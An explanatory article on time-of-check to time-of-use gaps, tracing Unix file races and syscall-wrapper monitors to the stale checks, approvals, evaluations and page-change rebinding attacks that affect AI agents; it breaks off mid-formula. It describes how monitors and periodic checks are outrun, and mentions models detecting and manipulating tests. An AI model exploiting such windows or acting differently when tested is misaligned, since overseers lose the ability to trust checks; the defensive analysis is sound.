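# Time-of-check to time-of-use gaps in monitoring AI agents

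## What a check establishes and how long it stays true

In a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw (TOCTOU, or TOCTTOU in older papers), a property that was true when it was checked, at the time of check, can be false by the time of use, when an action relies on it. The term comes from operating systems. In the standard example, a program checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name, but by then the name may point to a different file. The interval between the check and the use, or between one check and the next, is called the window.

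The same problem arises with AI agents, which are AI models together with the software that lets them read, remember, call tools and act in repeated steps. The people responsible for an agent run tests on it, approve some of its actions and read some of its work. They cannot do this continuously, so between checks they rely on the last result.

Suppose a software company's engineers try a coding agent on a few dozen tasks in the spring and like the results. They give it access to a repository, which holds a project's files and their history. The agent starts to submit pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone must accept, or "merge", before they become part of the project. After the first weeks, the engineers read its work only occasionally. By autumn they still rely on the spring trial, though the vendor has since replaced the model and somebody has rewritten the agent's instructions.

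How much agent-written code people review is hard to establish. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in public GitHub projects the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14% by early 2026, which is the steady rate for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports much less human review. It found a recorded review for 71.08% of agent-written pull requests, but only AI agents had done the reviewing in 57.63% of those cases, which leaves about 30% with any human review on record. The two studies cover different sets of pull requests, and people may read a change without leaving a comment. Human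 review seems common but patchy, and its measured extent depends heavily on what counts as a review.

### The parts of an agent that can change

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, the standing instructions, the list of available tools and a description of the working environment. The model then returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and one turn of a conversation can include hundreds of tool calls. While the model reasons between calls, it can rely only on its last observation.

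Almost every part of this arrangement can change. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can switch models mid-session, according to the company's *How Claude Code works*. Developers can edit the text file that contains project instructions. The agent also saves notes for itself, and the software loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them at the start of each session. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process at once, the software replaces it with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

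Tools can change too. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and Bolin notes that a server can change its list of tools during a conversation. The user can also change the agent's permissions mid-conversation, which determine which files and networks it can reach and when it must ask before acting.

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, memory, tools and permissions that was tested, in an environment that other people are also changing. Engineers keep using the name "our coding agent" as that combination changes.

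### The inference behind a periodic check

Anyone who relies on an earlier check infers that a property still holds because it held at the check and nothing relevant has changed since. The check is evidence only that the property held at that time. The assumption that nothing has changed needs separate support, such as a lock that prevents changes or a record that would show them. In practice, people often accept this assumption because nobody has told them otherwise.

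*Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, by Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, quotes McPhee's 1974 description of the danger for operating systems. The danger arises when there is a "time interval between a validity-check and the operation" that depends on it. Because several programs share the machine, the values that were checked "can deliberately be changed during this time interval", and the control program then performs an invalid operation.

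Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, named two conditions that must both hold for a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw to be exploitable. The programming condition holds when there is an interval between two events and the later event depends on the earlier one. The environmental condition holds when an attacker can, during that interval, affect the assumptions that the earlier event created. The same program can therefore be open to attack on one computer but safe on another where the attacker cannot alter the directory containing the file, even though the interval exists on both.

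What a name refers to can change in two ways after a check. The binding, or link, between the name and its object can change, so that the same name leads to a different object, or the object itself can change while the name still leads to it. Coding agents are exposed to both kinds of change. A product name may come to stand for a new model, and a tool's owner may rewrite what the tool does without renaming it.

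A good deal hangs on the word "relevant", since most changes are harmless. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, who studied agents that operate a web browser, gave the idea an exact form. Let $s_c$ be the state of a page when the agent observes it, and $s_u$ the state when the agent's chosen action $a$ takes effect. A vulnerability occurs when

$$s_c \neq s_u \;\land\; \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

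where $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ is the element or value that the action refers to in state $s$. The page must have changed, and the action must also land on something other than what the agent picked out. A new banner at the foot of the page usually meets only the left half of the condition.

Whether a change matters also depends on the use. A program about to overwrite a file doesn't need the old contents to have stayed the same, as Bishop and Dilger point out, but a program about to read the file does. In Claude Code, the software rather than the model enforces permission rules, according to Anthropic's documentation on permissions. If the company's coding agent gets a new model, the change therefore matters little to an earlier check that the rules block a certain command, but a great deal to an earlier finding that the agent writes careful code.

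By writing "deliberately", McPhee assumes an attacker, but agents can go wrong without one. Jiang and colleagues open with the home page of the magazine *Forbes*, where an advertisement loads shortly after the rest of the page and partly covers the area that a reader would click. An agent that planned its click before the advertisement appeared can open the advertisement instead, though nobody was targeting the agent. For oversight, the environmental condition is therefore better stated as whether anyone or anything can alter the checked property during the window. With an agent, someone or something nearly always can. The vendor, the developers and the owners of outside tools all change things during normal work, and so does the agent, which edits the project and writes its own notes.

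### Failures that look alike

When an agent that passed its checks later does harm, it is natural to suppose that something changed in between. Sometimes nothing did.

A check may be wrong from the start. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, relies on evaluations, which test a particular version of a model at a particular time. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that some evaluations from the first year lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. Without these techniques, a test can miss an ability that the model has. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. Still, testing more often would not fix this kind of error, because a weak test will tend to give the same low score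 each time.

A check's result can also be correct at first and become false later, which is the TOCTOU flaw in the strict sense. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), the first study of such flaws in agents built on language models, describes an agent that checks something external, such as a file or another service's response, which then changes before the agent uses it. The company's spring trial can fail in the same way over a longer period if the new model is less careful than the one the engineers tried.

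A check can be right about the test, and stay right, even though the test did not represent real use. Trial tasks may be shorter and tidier than work in the real repository. The model may also recognise that it is probably being tested and behave accordingly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) declines to guarantee some of its own safety criteria because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Neither problem depends on timing, so a test one minute before use would mislead just as much as one six months before.

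Rerunning the original test on the current agent helps tell these cases apart. If the agent passed in the spring and clearly fails in the autumn, something has changed. One failed task is weak evidence, since a model's output varies from run to run. If the agent passes again but still misbehaves at work, the test is probably at fault, and running it more often would help the company little.

In a TOCTOU flaw, a check goes stale before the action that relies on it. Slow discovery of harm is a separate problem, because the harm comes before the check that finds it. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records on a Monday and a reviewer discovers this three weeks later. The detection delay, the time from the harmful action to its discovery, is three weeks whether or not anybody relied on an outdated check. Revalidation, which means repeating a check just before the action that depends on it,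 can stop an action whose justification has lapsed, but it does not find damage already done.

### Four kinds of check and their windows

People who oversee agents rely on four main kinds of check, with windows that run from a fraction of a second to several months.

| Check | What it verifies | What later relies on it | Typical window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before an action | The file, page or other surroundings are as the agent supposes | The action | Fractions of a second to seconds |
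| Approval of a permission or tool | The command or tool is acceptable | Every later use that needs no fresh approval | Days to months |
| Evaluation of a version | The model or agent is able and well behaved enough for its job | Its release and continued use | Months |
| Review of sampled activity | The actions in the sample were harmless | The decision to leave the agent running | Minutes to weeks |

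The window before an action is mostly the model's thinking time. Jiang and colleagues report that it lasts seconds, and sometimes longer, for browser agents. Their defence, a second check immediately before the action, cuts it to around a hundred milliseconds. It cannot reach zero because browsers don't let outside programs check and act atomically, in a single step during which the page cannot change. Research on this is still new, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, counts only two papers in the category.

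Approvals last much longer. When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests, the user can agree once or choose not to be asked again. The second choice creates a grant, a recorded permission that lets the agent take certain actions without asking. According to Anthropic, a grant for a command like this one carries over to future sessions anywhere in the repository, while an approval to modify files ends with the session. The grant specifies the command, but the tests that the command runs keep changing with the project.

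Developers evaluate models on a schedule or in response to particular events. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report comes out, the old one may therefore describe the situation about seven months earlier. The company adds separate analyses when it judges a model to be significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, which shortens the gap for the models that matter most. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI ties assessments to events. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must carry out a full risk assessment before they release a model that could pose systemic risks and before they make a significant update to one.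 Event triggers suit checks better because they respond to change, but somebody first has to decide that a change is significant.

Shortening the window can also make the checks themselves less reliable. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its evaluations from three months to six. It explained in its history of the policy that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The company accepted a longer window so that each check was less likely to be wrong.

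Reviewers sample an agent's activity both to find harm that has already happened and to help decide whether to let the agent continue. Using last week's clean sample to predict next week's conduct assumes that things stay the same, just as relying on an evaluation does. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written pull requests merge several times faster than human-written ones, so a reviewer who keeps to the old weekly schedule will find more of the code already in use.

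## The original problem in operating systems

The shortest of these gaps also has the longest history. Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux and macOS, lets some programs run with their owner's privileges instead of those of the person who starts them. Bishop and Dilger discuss xterm, a program that opens a command-line window. When xterm ran as root, the administrator account, it could read and change every file on the machine. It could also log the session to a file the user named, so it needed a way to reject files that belonged to somebody else.

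In 1979, Unix gained a system call named `access`, which reports whether the person who started a program may read or write a given file. A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The program calls `access` with the file's name and, if the answer is yes, calls `open` with the same name.

Between the two calls, the user can replace the file with a link to the system's password file. The kernel has then approved the user's own harmless file, but the program, running with root's privileges, opens the password file. Both calls work as documented, but the program wrongly assumes that the name refers to the same file both times. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, quote the warning in the FreeBSD and Mac OS X manuals that `access` "should never be used".

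### Names and descriptors

A Unix program can refer to a file by a path name or by a file descriptor. To find the file at a path name such as `/home/ann/report`, the kernel starts at the top directory, finds `home`, looks inside it for `ann`, and looks inside that for `report`. It repeats this lookup each time a program uses the name. A descriptor is a number that the kernel returns when a program opens a file, and it refers directly to that file. If somebody later renames a directory or gives the old name to another file, the descriptor still refers to the original.

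Anyone who can change one step in the directions can change where they end. Bishop and Dilger put this formally. Let $w(I, x)$ be true if an untrusted user can alter, during the interval $I$, what $x$ refers to. For a file $f$ inside directories $d_1$ to $d_n$,

$$w(I, d_1/d_2/\dots/d_n/f) = w(I, d_1) \lor w(I, d_2) \lor \dots \lor w(I, d_n) \lor w(I, f)$$

A single vulnerable directory therefore makes the whole path untrustworthy. If the path includes a symbolic link, which is a file containing another path, a vulnerable directory in that other path has the same effect.

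From this difference, Bishop and Dilger worked out which pairs of calls leave room for a change of binding:

| First call refers to the file by | Second call refers to it by | Can the binding change in between? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Name | Yes |
| Name, without returning a descriptor | Descriptor | Yes |
| Descriptor | Name | Yes |
| Name, returning a descriptor | That descriptor | No |
| Descriptor | The same descriptor | No |

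A descriptor settles only which file the program is using. Another program may still rewrite the contents.

Opening the file first and then checking permissions through the descriptor does not fix the problem, as Tsafrir and colleagues explain. Permission to read a file depends on the file's own settings and on those of every directory along the path. A user cannot read a file in a private directory, even if the file's own settings let everyone read it. The program can get the file's settings from the descriptor, but not the directory's. One file can also have several path names, some open to a given user and some not, so the program cannot tell from the descriptor alone whether that user may read the file.

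The flaw extends beyond `access` and `open`. In *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, Wei and Pu (2005) listed 20 Linux calls that can establish something about a named file and 16 that can rely on it. They then paired calls that act on the same kind of object (file, directory or link), which gave 224 risky pairs. Many of these contain no explicit check. For example, a program that creates a file and then changes its permissions by name relies on the name still referring to the file it created.

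A risky pair becomes a vulnerability only if an attacker can alter the path and gains something from doing so, usually because the program has higher privileges than the attacker. Wei and Pu monitored about 130 common Linux utilities and found five potential flaws. They confirmed flaws in the software installer rpm and the text editors vi and emacs by writing working attacks. They could observe only the parts of each program that their tests exercised, so they may have missed others. They also counted 20 public security advisories about such flaws between 2000 and 2004, 11 of which involved flaws that could give an attacker root privileges.

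### Requiring an attacker to win many races

Dean and Hu wanted to make `access` safe without changing the kernel, and they began by proving that no fully reliable method exists under three assumptions. They assumed that a program can check permission only through the file's name, that no single call both checks permission and returns a descriptor, and that the attacker can win every race to change which file the name refers to. Such an attacker swaps in a permitted file just before each permission check and the forbidden file before every other call. The results are consistent however many calls the program makes, so it cannot detect the swaps.

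Dean and Hu then questioned the third assumption, because real attackers often lose the race. On a FreeBSD machine with one processor, their attack on the ordinary `access` and `open` sequence succeeded 14 times in a million attempts. On an early-1990s workstation, it succeeded 1,316 times in a million. They explained that on a single processor a program usually runs for tens of milliseconds before another program gets a turn, and a faster processor fits more work into each turn. On a machine with two processors, the attacker can run at the same time as its victim, and the attack succeeded 117,573 times in a million.

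Their defence repeats the sequence. The program calls `access` and `open`, then does so again for $k$ further rounds, checking each time that it has opened the same file as before. To get through, an attacker must show the permitted file to every `access` and the same forbidden file to every `open`. That requires a switch between each call and the next, or $K = 2k + 1$ successful races. If each race is independent and the attacker wins it with probability $p$, then

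$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \approx p^K$$

If $p = 0.1$, close to the result on the two-processor machine, and the defender uses seven extra rounds, the attacker must win 15 races. The chance of that is $0.1^{15}$, or one in a million billion. A million attempts took Dean and Hu about 13 hours on the FreeBSD machine, so at that speed an attacker would need roughly one and a half million years on average. The defender's work grows only in proportion to the number of rounds.

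Dean and Hu acknowledged that real races are not independent. They wrote that the greatest danger was an attacker that synchronised exactly with the program, which would bring $p$ close to 1. They therefore recommended random delays before each call. To test the idea, they made the races artificially easy to win by having the program pause after every call. With fixed pauses, the attacker succeeded almost every time, even against several extra rounds. With partly random pauses, five extra rounds cut its successes on Linux from 99,992 to 550 in 100,000 attempts. The defence worked as the formula predicted, as long as the attacker could not tell what the program was doing.

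The following year, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues showed that an attacker could tell, in a paper that reused Dean and Hu's main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. Against seven extra rounds, their attack won 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and 100 on Solaris. Against 100 extra rounds, it still won between 22 and all 100 trials, depending on the system. By the formula above, even 22 wins in 100 against 201 consecutive races means the attacker won each race more than 99% of the time.

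The attack worked because the user supplies the file name. Some names take the kernel longer to look up than others, and if the kernel has to fetch directories from disk, the program waits while others run. An attacker could therefore choose a name that made the program wait at every call. The attacker could also tell when each call had begun from records that any user could read, and made its switch while the program was waiting. Random delays did not help, because the attacker reacted to each call and did not need to predict its timing. Borisov and colleagues also defeated a stronger version of the defence, in which the program made its calls in random order.

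Hu later wrote on his publications page that the scheme had been "beautifully and thoroughly demolished". He added that the theory was still valid but assumed that the attacker had a real chance of losing.

Borisov and colleagues recommended letting the kernel do the checking. The privileged program starts a helper that has only the user's own rights. The kernel lets the helper open the file only if the user may read it, and the helper then passes the file descriptor back to the privileged program. This took 135 microseconds on their Linux machine, compared with 30 for Dean and Hu's method with seven rounds and 3 for the unsafe original. Tsafrir and colleagues objected that giving up privileges and passing descriptors both work differently across versions of Unix, so programmers still lacked a portable solution.

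### Shortening each race

Tsafrir and colleagues kept the repeated checks but changed their order. Dean and Hu's program looked up the whole path each time, so it visited a path with parts *a*, *b* and *c* in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *a*, *b*, *c*. A user could therefore lengthen the time between two visits to the same part by making the path very long. The new program followed the path itself, one part at a time, and finished all the repeated checks on *a* before moving to *b*. Looking up a single part takes little time, and adding more parts no longer lengthens the interval between checks.

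For their test, Tsafrir and colleagues gave the attacker an advantage that no real attacker would have. The defending program announced each step in shared memory just before taking it. If a round takes time $t$ and the attacker wins it with probability $p$, the expected time until it wins $k$ rounds in a row is

$$B_k = t \cdot p^{-k}$$

On two of the five machines, the best attackers won nearly 6% of rounds. But an attacker could raise $p$ only by slowing the program down, which made each round longer and so raised $t$. With files on a local disk, the most successful attacker would have needed a little over a month to win seven rounds in a row, about two and a half years for eight, and 53 years for nine. With files reached over a network, an attacker on one machine would have needed only about ten months for nine rounds and under six years for ten.

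Tsafrir and colleagues estimated these figures from measured values of $p$ and $t$, and said that the figures did not prove the method secure. The method relied on attackers being unable to consistently slow down the lookup of a single part. *Exploiting Unix File-System Races via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2009) reported defeating this defence too. An algorithmic complexity attack uses inputs that make an algorithm run far more slowly than usual. The same attack broke a 2003 tool that monitored from inside the kernel for interference between related calls.

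Repeating a check makes an attack less likely to succeed only if the attacker can't control its chance of winning each race. In 2004 that chance was limited by disk and processor speeds, which seemed fixed but depended partly on what the attacker had the machine do. Random inspections similarly lose much of their value if the inspected party can tell when one is coming.

Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues (2008), in *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode Path Resolution*, replaced their earlier probabilistic method with a more durable, deterministic one that also ran considerably faster. As their earlier paper had suggested, a program can follow the path itself, opening each directory in turn, reading its owner and permissions through the open descriptor, and deciding whether the user may go further. This recovers the information about directories that a descriptor for the final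 file lacks. Each check applies to an object that the program has already opened, so changing a name afterwards no longer redirects the check.

### Monitors that check a different copy

Security monitors can have the same flaw. Watson's 2007 paper *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* examined a common way of adding security rules to an operating system. A system call wrapper intercepts a program's requests before the kernel handles them, and can refuse, alter or record them. It often inspects the results as well. Research systems and commercial anti-virus products used wrappers because they didn't require changes to the kernel's own code.

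On paper, a wrapper closely resembles what security engineers call a reference monitor, a checkpoint that nobody can tamper with, that every request must pass through, and that is small enough to analyse fully. In his lecture slides *Concurrency and security*, Watson (2008) objected that the diagram of this design has "no time axis". The wrapper and the kernel act at different moments, which the diagram does not show.

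When a program makes a request, the request itself contains short values, such as a process number, and the wrapper and the kernel use the same copy. Longer values, such as a file name or a network address, stay in the program's memory, and the request contains only their location. The wrapper copies these values from memory to check them, and the kernel later makes its own copy to act on. Another part of the program can change the memory between the two copies, so even a wrapper that sees every request can approve one file name while the kernel opens a different file.

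Audit logs are open to the same error. Some wrappers record a request from their own copy, before or after the kernel acts, so the log can describe something that never happened. Watson demonstrated this on a prerelease version of Sudo, a widely used program for running commands with another user's rights. Its monitoring mode recorded false command lines, which an attacker could use to hide all later activity. Wrappers that replaced a dangerous value with a safe one had a related flaw, because the program could overwrite the safe value before the kernel read it.

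Of the 23 wrappers that came with one toolkit, 16 had at least one such vulnerability. Among the examples Watson describes in detail, the sound wrappers relied on the number identifying the type of call or on the kernel's own record of the program's privileges. A program cannot change either by rewriting its own memory.

Shorter windows did not make the attacks measurably harder. Wrappers that ran entirely inside the kernel often left a window of 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or about two to five microseconds on Watson's machine. Sudo's monitoring mode left more than 430,000 cycles, or about an eighth of a millisecond. Watson's attacks succeeded every time across the packages he tested. On a single processor, an attacker could also widen the window by making the kernel wait for data from disk, much as Borisov and colleagues had done. In his slides, Watson warns programmers that attackers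 may find unexpected ways to widen even a narrow window.

The fix is to check the copy that the kernel will use. One research system kept a protected copy of each value for both the wrapper and the kernel to use, although the extra copying slowed the machine considerably. Another approach is message passing, in which the program hands over the complete request at once and can't alter it afterwards. Developers also tried locking the relevant memory during a call, but this can disrupt legitimate programs that keep other data in the same block. Watson also found errors in the version of this he tested.

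Sharing a copy guarantees only that both sides read the same characters. If those characters are a file name, the name can still come to refer to a different file between the check and the action. Watson therefore favoured moving the checks into the kernel, next to the operations they protect. The kernel can look up the object, lock it, check permission and act before it releases the lock. Linux, FreeBSD and macOS all adopted frameworks for placing security checks inside the kernel, though they differ in how much they keep locked during a check. Moving the checks meant changing the kernel, and wrappers had been popular because they avoided that.

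### Checking and acting in one step

File operations can avoid the problem in a similar way if a single call both checks and acts. Unix programs can ask the kernel to create a file only if no file of that name exists. The kernel checks the name and creates the file in one atomic step, so no other process can put a file there in between. A program that checks the name in one call and creates the file in another doesn't have this protection.

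Watson's work shows that a Unix call can pause while the kernel is still copying the request, so individual calls are less atomic than Dean and Hu describe. A call that combines a check with an action is safe only if the kernel applies both to the same object and prevents relevant changes until both are complete.

Combined calls also cover only the conditions their designers anticipated. Linux and FreeBSD programs can tell `open` to refuse a symbolic link, but Tsafrir and colleagues point out that this applies only to the last part of a path, so an earlier directory may still be a link that an attacker can redirect. Dean and Hu proposed a version of `open` that would apply the user's permissions instead of the program's, which would remove the need for `access`. Other researchers designed file systems that let a programmer mark several calls as one transaction, but in 2008 Tsafrir and colleagues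 found that such systems were still uncommon.

When no suitable combined call exists, a program can open the file once and use the descriptor from then on. Unix offers descriptor versions of many common operations, including changing a file's owner or permissions. Using the descriptor keeps every later step on the same file, though the program may still have opened the wrong file at the start.

### Recent cases

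Programmers still make these mistakes. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws, lists TOCTOU races as type 367. In the public vulnerability database GCVE, the page *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* listed 1,403 vulnerabilities of this type, the latest from late August 2026. That is a cumulative count of reported flaws, including some that don't involve files, so it can't show whether the problem is becoming more or less common. One of the flaws involving files was in rsync, a widely used program for copying files between computers. According to GCVE, versions up to 3.4.2 used path names in about a dozen kinds of call, which let a local attacker redirect operations to files outside the permitted area.

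Canonical, which develops the Linux distribution Ubuntu, has for example been replacing the GNU versions of basic file commands with uutils, a rewrite in the programming language Rust. Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, reports that a security audit found 113 issues, 44 of which received entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. Because of TOCTOU races, Canonical kept the GNU commands for copying, moving and deleting files (`cp`, `mv` and `rm`) in Ubuntu 26.04. Rust prevents many errors in how a program uses its own memory, but every program on the machine shares the file system, so Rust's compiler cannot guarantee that a path name will keep referring to the same file.

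Bishop and Dilger would have recognized the individual flaws. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35359* (2026), the new `cp` checked by name that the source was not a symbolic link, then called `open` in a way that would follow a link if one had since appeared. The kernel already had an option to refuse the link, but `cp` did not use it. When the new `mv` moved a file to another device, it deleted whatever was at the destination and then created the new file as a separate step. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35364* (2026) explains that an attacker could place a link there between the two steps and cause a privileged user to overwrite some other file.

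Another flaw in `mv` could leave a moved file with the wrong security labels. The command copied the labels through several calls, each of which looked up the path again. If somebody swapped files between the calls, the result could carry a mixture of labels from different files. The attacker needed an account on the machine and permission to write to the directory. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35354* (2026) rates the flaw as medium, at 4.7 out of 10. By 11 November 2026, nearly seven months after publishing the entry, Ubuntu listed fixed versions for its 26.04 and 26.10 releases.

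## Files and web pages that change before an AI agent acts on them

A Unix program can check a file and open it within a few microseconds, but an AI agent needs several seconds for the equivalent step because a language model has to read what the agent observed and decide what to do next. The delay is easiest to measure in GUI agents, which operate a computer through its graphical user interface. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed the model Claude Opus 4.6 on ten ordinary desktop tasks, from the capture of a screenshot to the action that followed. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. In *Mind the Gap: Action Rebinding Attacks against Android GUI Agents*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured average gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds on Android phones. In one example, a call comes in while the agent is preparing to send a message,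 and its tap answers the call instead.

With a window this long, a busy page can change between the check and the agent's action by chance, without an attacker. If a panel on the page changes once a minute, a window of 6.5 seconds will include a change about one time in nine, and a window of three microseconds about one time in 20 million. Anyone exploiting a file race, by contrast, had to try many times or find a way to slow the program down.

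It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary use. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 100 desktop tasks and classed about 17% of their actions as stale, meaning a change on the screen had made a valid action invalid. But they inferred this from screen changes, and the monitor they built to discard invalid actions did so only about three times per hundred tasks, so many of the changes they counted may have been harmless.

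*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 26.3% of the failures it examined to screen evidence that was nonexistent, stale or tied to the wrong target. That category also includes checks that were wrong from the start. For example, one desktop agent always gave its model a screen size of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size.

### A price that rises while the agent reasons

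Under the condition that Jiang and colleagues set out, a flaw exists when the page has changed and the same action now refers to a different element or value. One of their test pages sells plane tickets. The user tells the agent to buy if the price is at most 600 dollars. The agent captures the page when the price is 500 dollars, and while the model reasons, the price rises to 700. The agent then clicks the purchase button. In their notation, with prices in dollars,

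$$\mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) = 500 \qquad \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u) = 700$$

The button has not moved, so the click lands where the agent aimed it, but it now commits the user to a price that violates the instruction. The next page doesn't show the new price either, so the agent can't notice the change later.

A rise to 550 dollars would also have met the condition, because any change in the value does, even though the purchase would still have been within the user's 600-dollar limit. Software that monitors the page without knowing the user's instruction cannot distinguish a change that stays within the limit from one that exceeds it, and this causes many of the problems with the defences.

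### Between one tool call and the next

Agents that work entirely through tools have a similar window between calls. Lilienthal and Hong studied it with TOCTOU-Bench, a set of tasks adapted from AgentDojo, an existing test environment with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office software. Each AgentDojo task comes with a reference sequence of tool calls that solves it. They kept 66 of the original 97 tasks, removing those designed to test malicious instructions and those that needed only one call, since a check and a use require at least two.

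Lilienthal and Hong then read each reference sequence and checked whether an early call looked something up and a later call depended on it not having changed. In one task, the user asks the agent to find the channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply there. Somebody could delete the channel or the question before the agent replies. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks as vulnerable, meaning that a change between the calls could matter, whether or not one ever occurs.

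Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences using GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. One was prompt rewriting, in which a model rephrases the user's request before the agent plans its work. For example, a request to check whether a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment. The number of tasks for which the agent produced a vulnerable plan fell from 55 to 53, and no safe plan became vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the requests were already so explicit that rewording left the agent little choice of tools. Rewording also cannot supply a tool that checks and acts in one call, so an agent without such a tool still has to make two calls.

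Their second defence, state integrity monitoring, tries to detect risky sequences automatically. GPT-4o reads the descriptions of the available tools and judges, for every ordered pair, whether the first could serve as a check for the second. The software then watches for those pairs while the agent works. It caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences, but only 14% of those the agent produced. A tool's description doesn't show what the user wants or whether two particular calls depend on each other. The people who labelled the tasks could take both into account.

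Tool fusing replaces a risky pair of calls with one combined tool, so the model doesn't have to interpret the first result before the second call begins. In the messaging environment, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. A short gap remains, and Lilienthal and Hong don't describe any lock on the data during it, although they call the fused tool atomic.

The measured gap can also leave out the delay that matters. In one of the published logs, the agent reads a blog, writes a list of employees' hobbies and asks to post it on the company's website. The software then substitutes a tool that fetches a page and posts, but the list is already written, and the log shows no comparison between the newly fetched page and the one the agent read. The tool fetches and posts in quick succession, but the list is still based on the earlier reading. Fusing the check and the action therefore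 works best when simple code can decide from the result of the check whether to go ahead.

With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% measures something different from the 85% of tasks (56 of 66) labelled vulnerable. People assigned those labels by reading reference solutions, while the 12% refers to runs that the agent carried out. Lilienthal and Hong do not explain how they counted those runs.

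The 12% figure may count the runs in which the automatic detector raised an alarm. The detector caught 14% of the agent's 55 vulnerable plans, or about eight, and eight out of 66 is 12%. If so, the fall to 8% means about three fewer alarms, which could reflect safer plans or more missed flaws. Either way, it is hard to conclude from these figures that the defences removed a third of the risk.

### Coordinates and page elements

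Jiang and colleagues built DynWeb, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. It has nine constructed pages that change on a fixed schedule. They tested ten widely used open-source agents on all nine pages and on five real websites, and sorted the changes into three types.

| Type of change | Example | Constructed pages | Real sites | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link to an article | 3 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
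| Data | A ticket price rises above the user's limit | 4 | 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time login code runs out before the agent submits it | 2 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

Seven agents failed every case. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, withstood all five layout changes and failed everything else.

The agents differed in how they acted on the page. Some agents give the browser a pair of screen coordinates, and the browser clicks whatever is there when the click arrives. Others choose an element from the document object model, or DOM, the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. The click then follows the chosen button if it moves, and usually fails if the button disappears instead of landing on something else. Like a file descriptor, a reference to an element keeps pointing to the same object but does not stop its contents from changing, so it gave no protection when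 a price rose or a login code expired.

An agent called Midscene reads the page's structure (the DOM) as well as the screen, but it clicks by coordinates. It still failed the layout cases, as did the agents that work only from screenshots.

These results show that the agents had almost no protection, but not how often agents fail in practice. Jiang and colleagues timed the constructed pages to change while the model was reasoning. The real sites changed on their own, but some of the failures on them matter little. On Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, for example, an agent failed if it reported a share or bitcoin price that had since moved. A person reading out a live price would often fail the same test. The rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon are better evidence, because an agent that clicked by coordinates opened a different promotion from the one the user had named.

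### Validation before execution

The defence that Jiang and colleagues propose is a form of revalidation. It works as follows.

1. When the agent captures the page, the software starts two monitors that browsers already provide. One records elements that appear or disappear, along with changes to their text and to properties such as whether a button works. The other records changes in the size of visible elements. The software ignores purely cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour.
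2. Both monitors keep recording while the model reasons.
3. Once the model has chosen an action, the software reads the records immediately before carrying it out.
4. If the records are empty, the software performs the action and removes the monitors. If they contain anything, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

Jiang and colleagues added this to OpenAI's sample computer-use agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times, counting a case as a failure if even one run went wrong. The unprotected agent failed every case, and the protected agent failed none. They also tried adding a warning about page updates to the agent's instructions, but it made no measurable difference, because even a careful model could still be working from an old view of the page.

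The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and left about 0.13 seconds of the window. For a panel that changes once a minute, this reduces the chance of a change during the window to about one in 460. The monitors also report changes with a slight delay, so the records may not yet include a very recent change.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could still hit this smaller window. They assumed that the attacker knows that reasoning takes between $a$ and $b$ seconds but cannot tell when it ends. If every duration in that range is equally likely and the remaining window $w$ is shorter than the range, the attacker's best chance is

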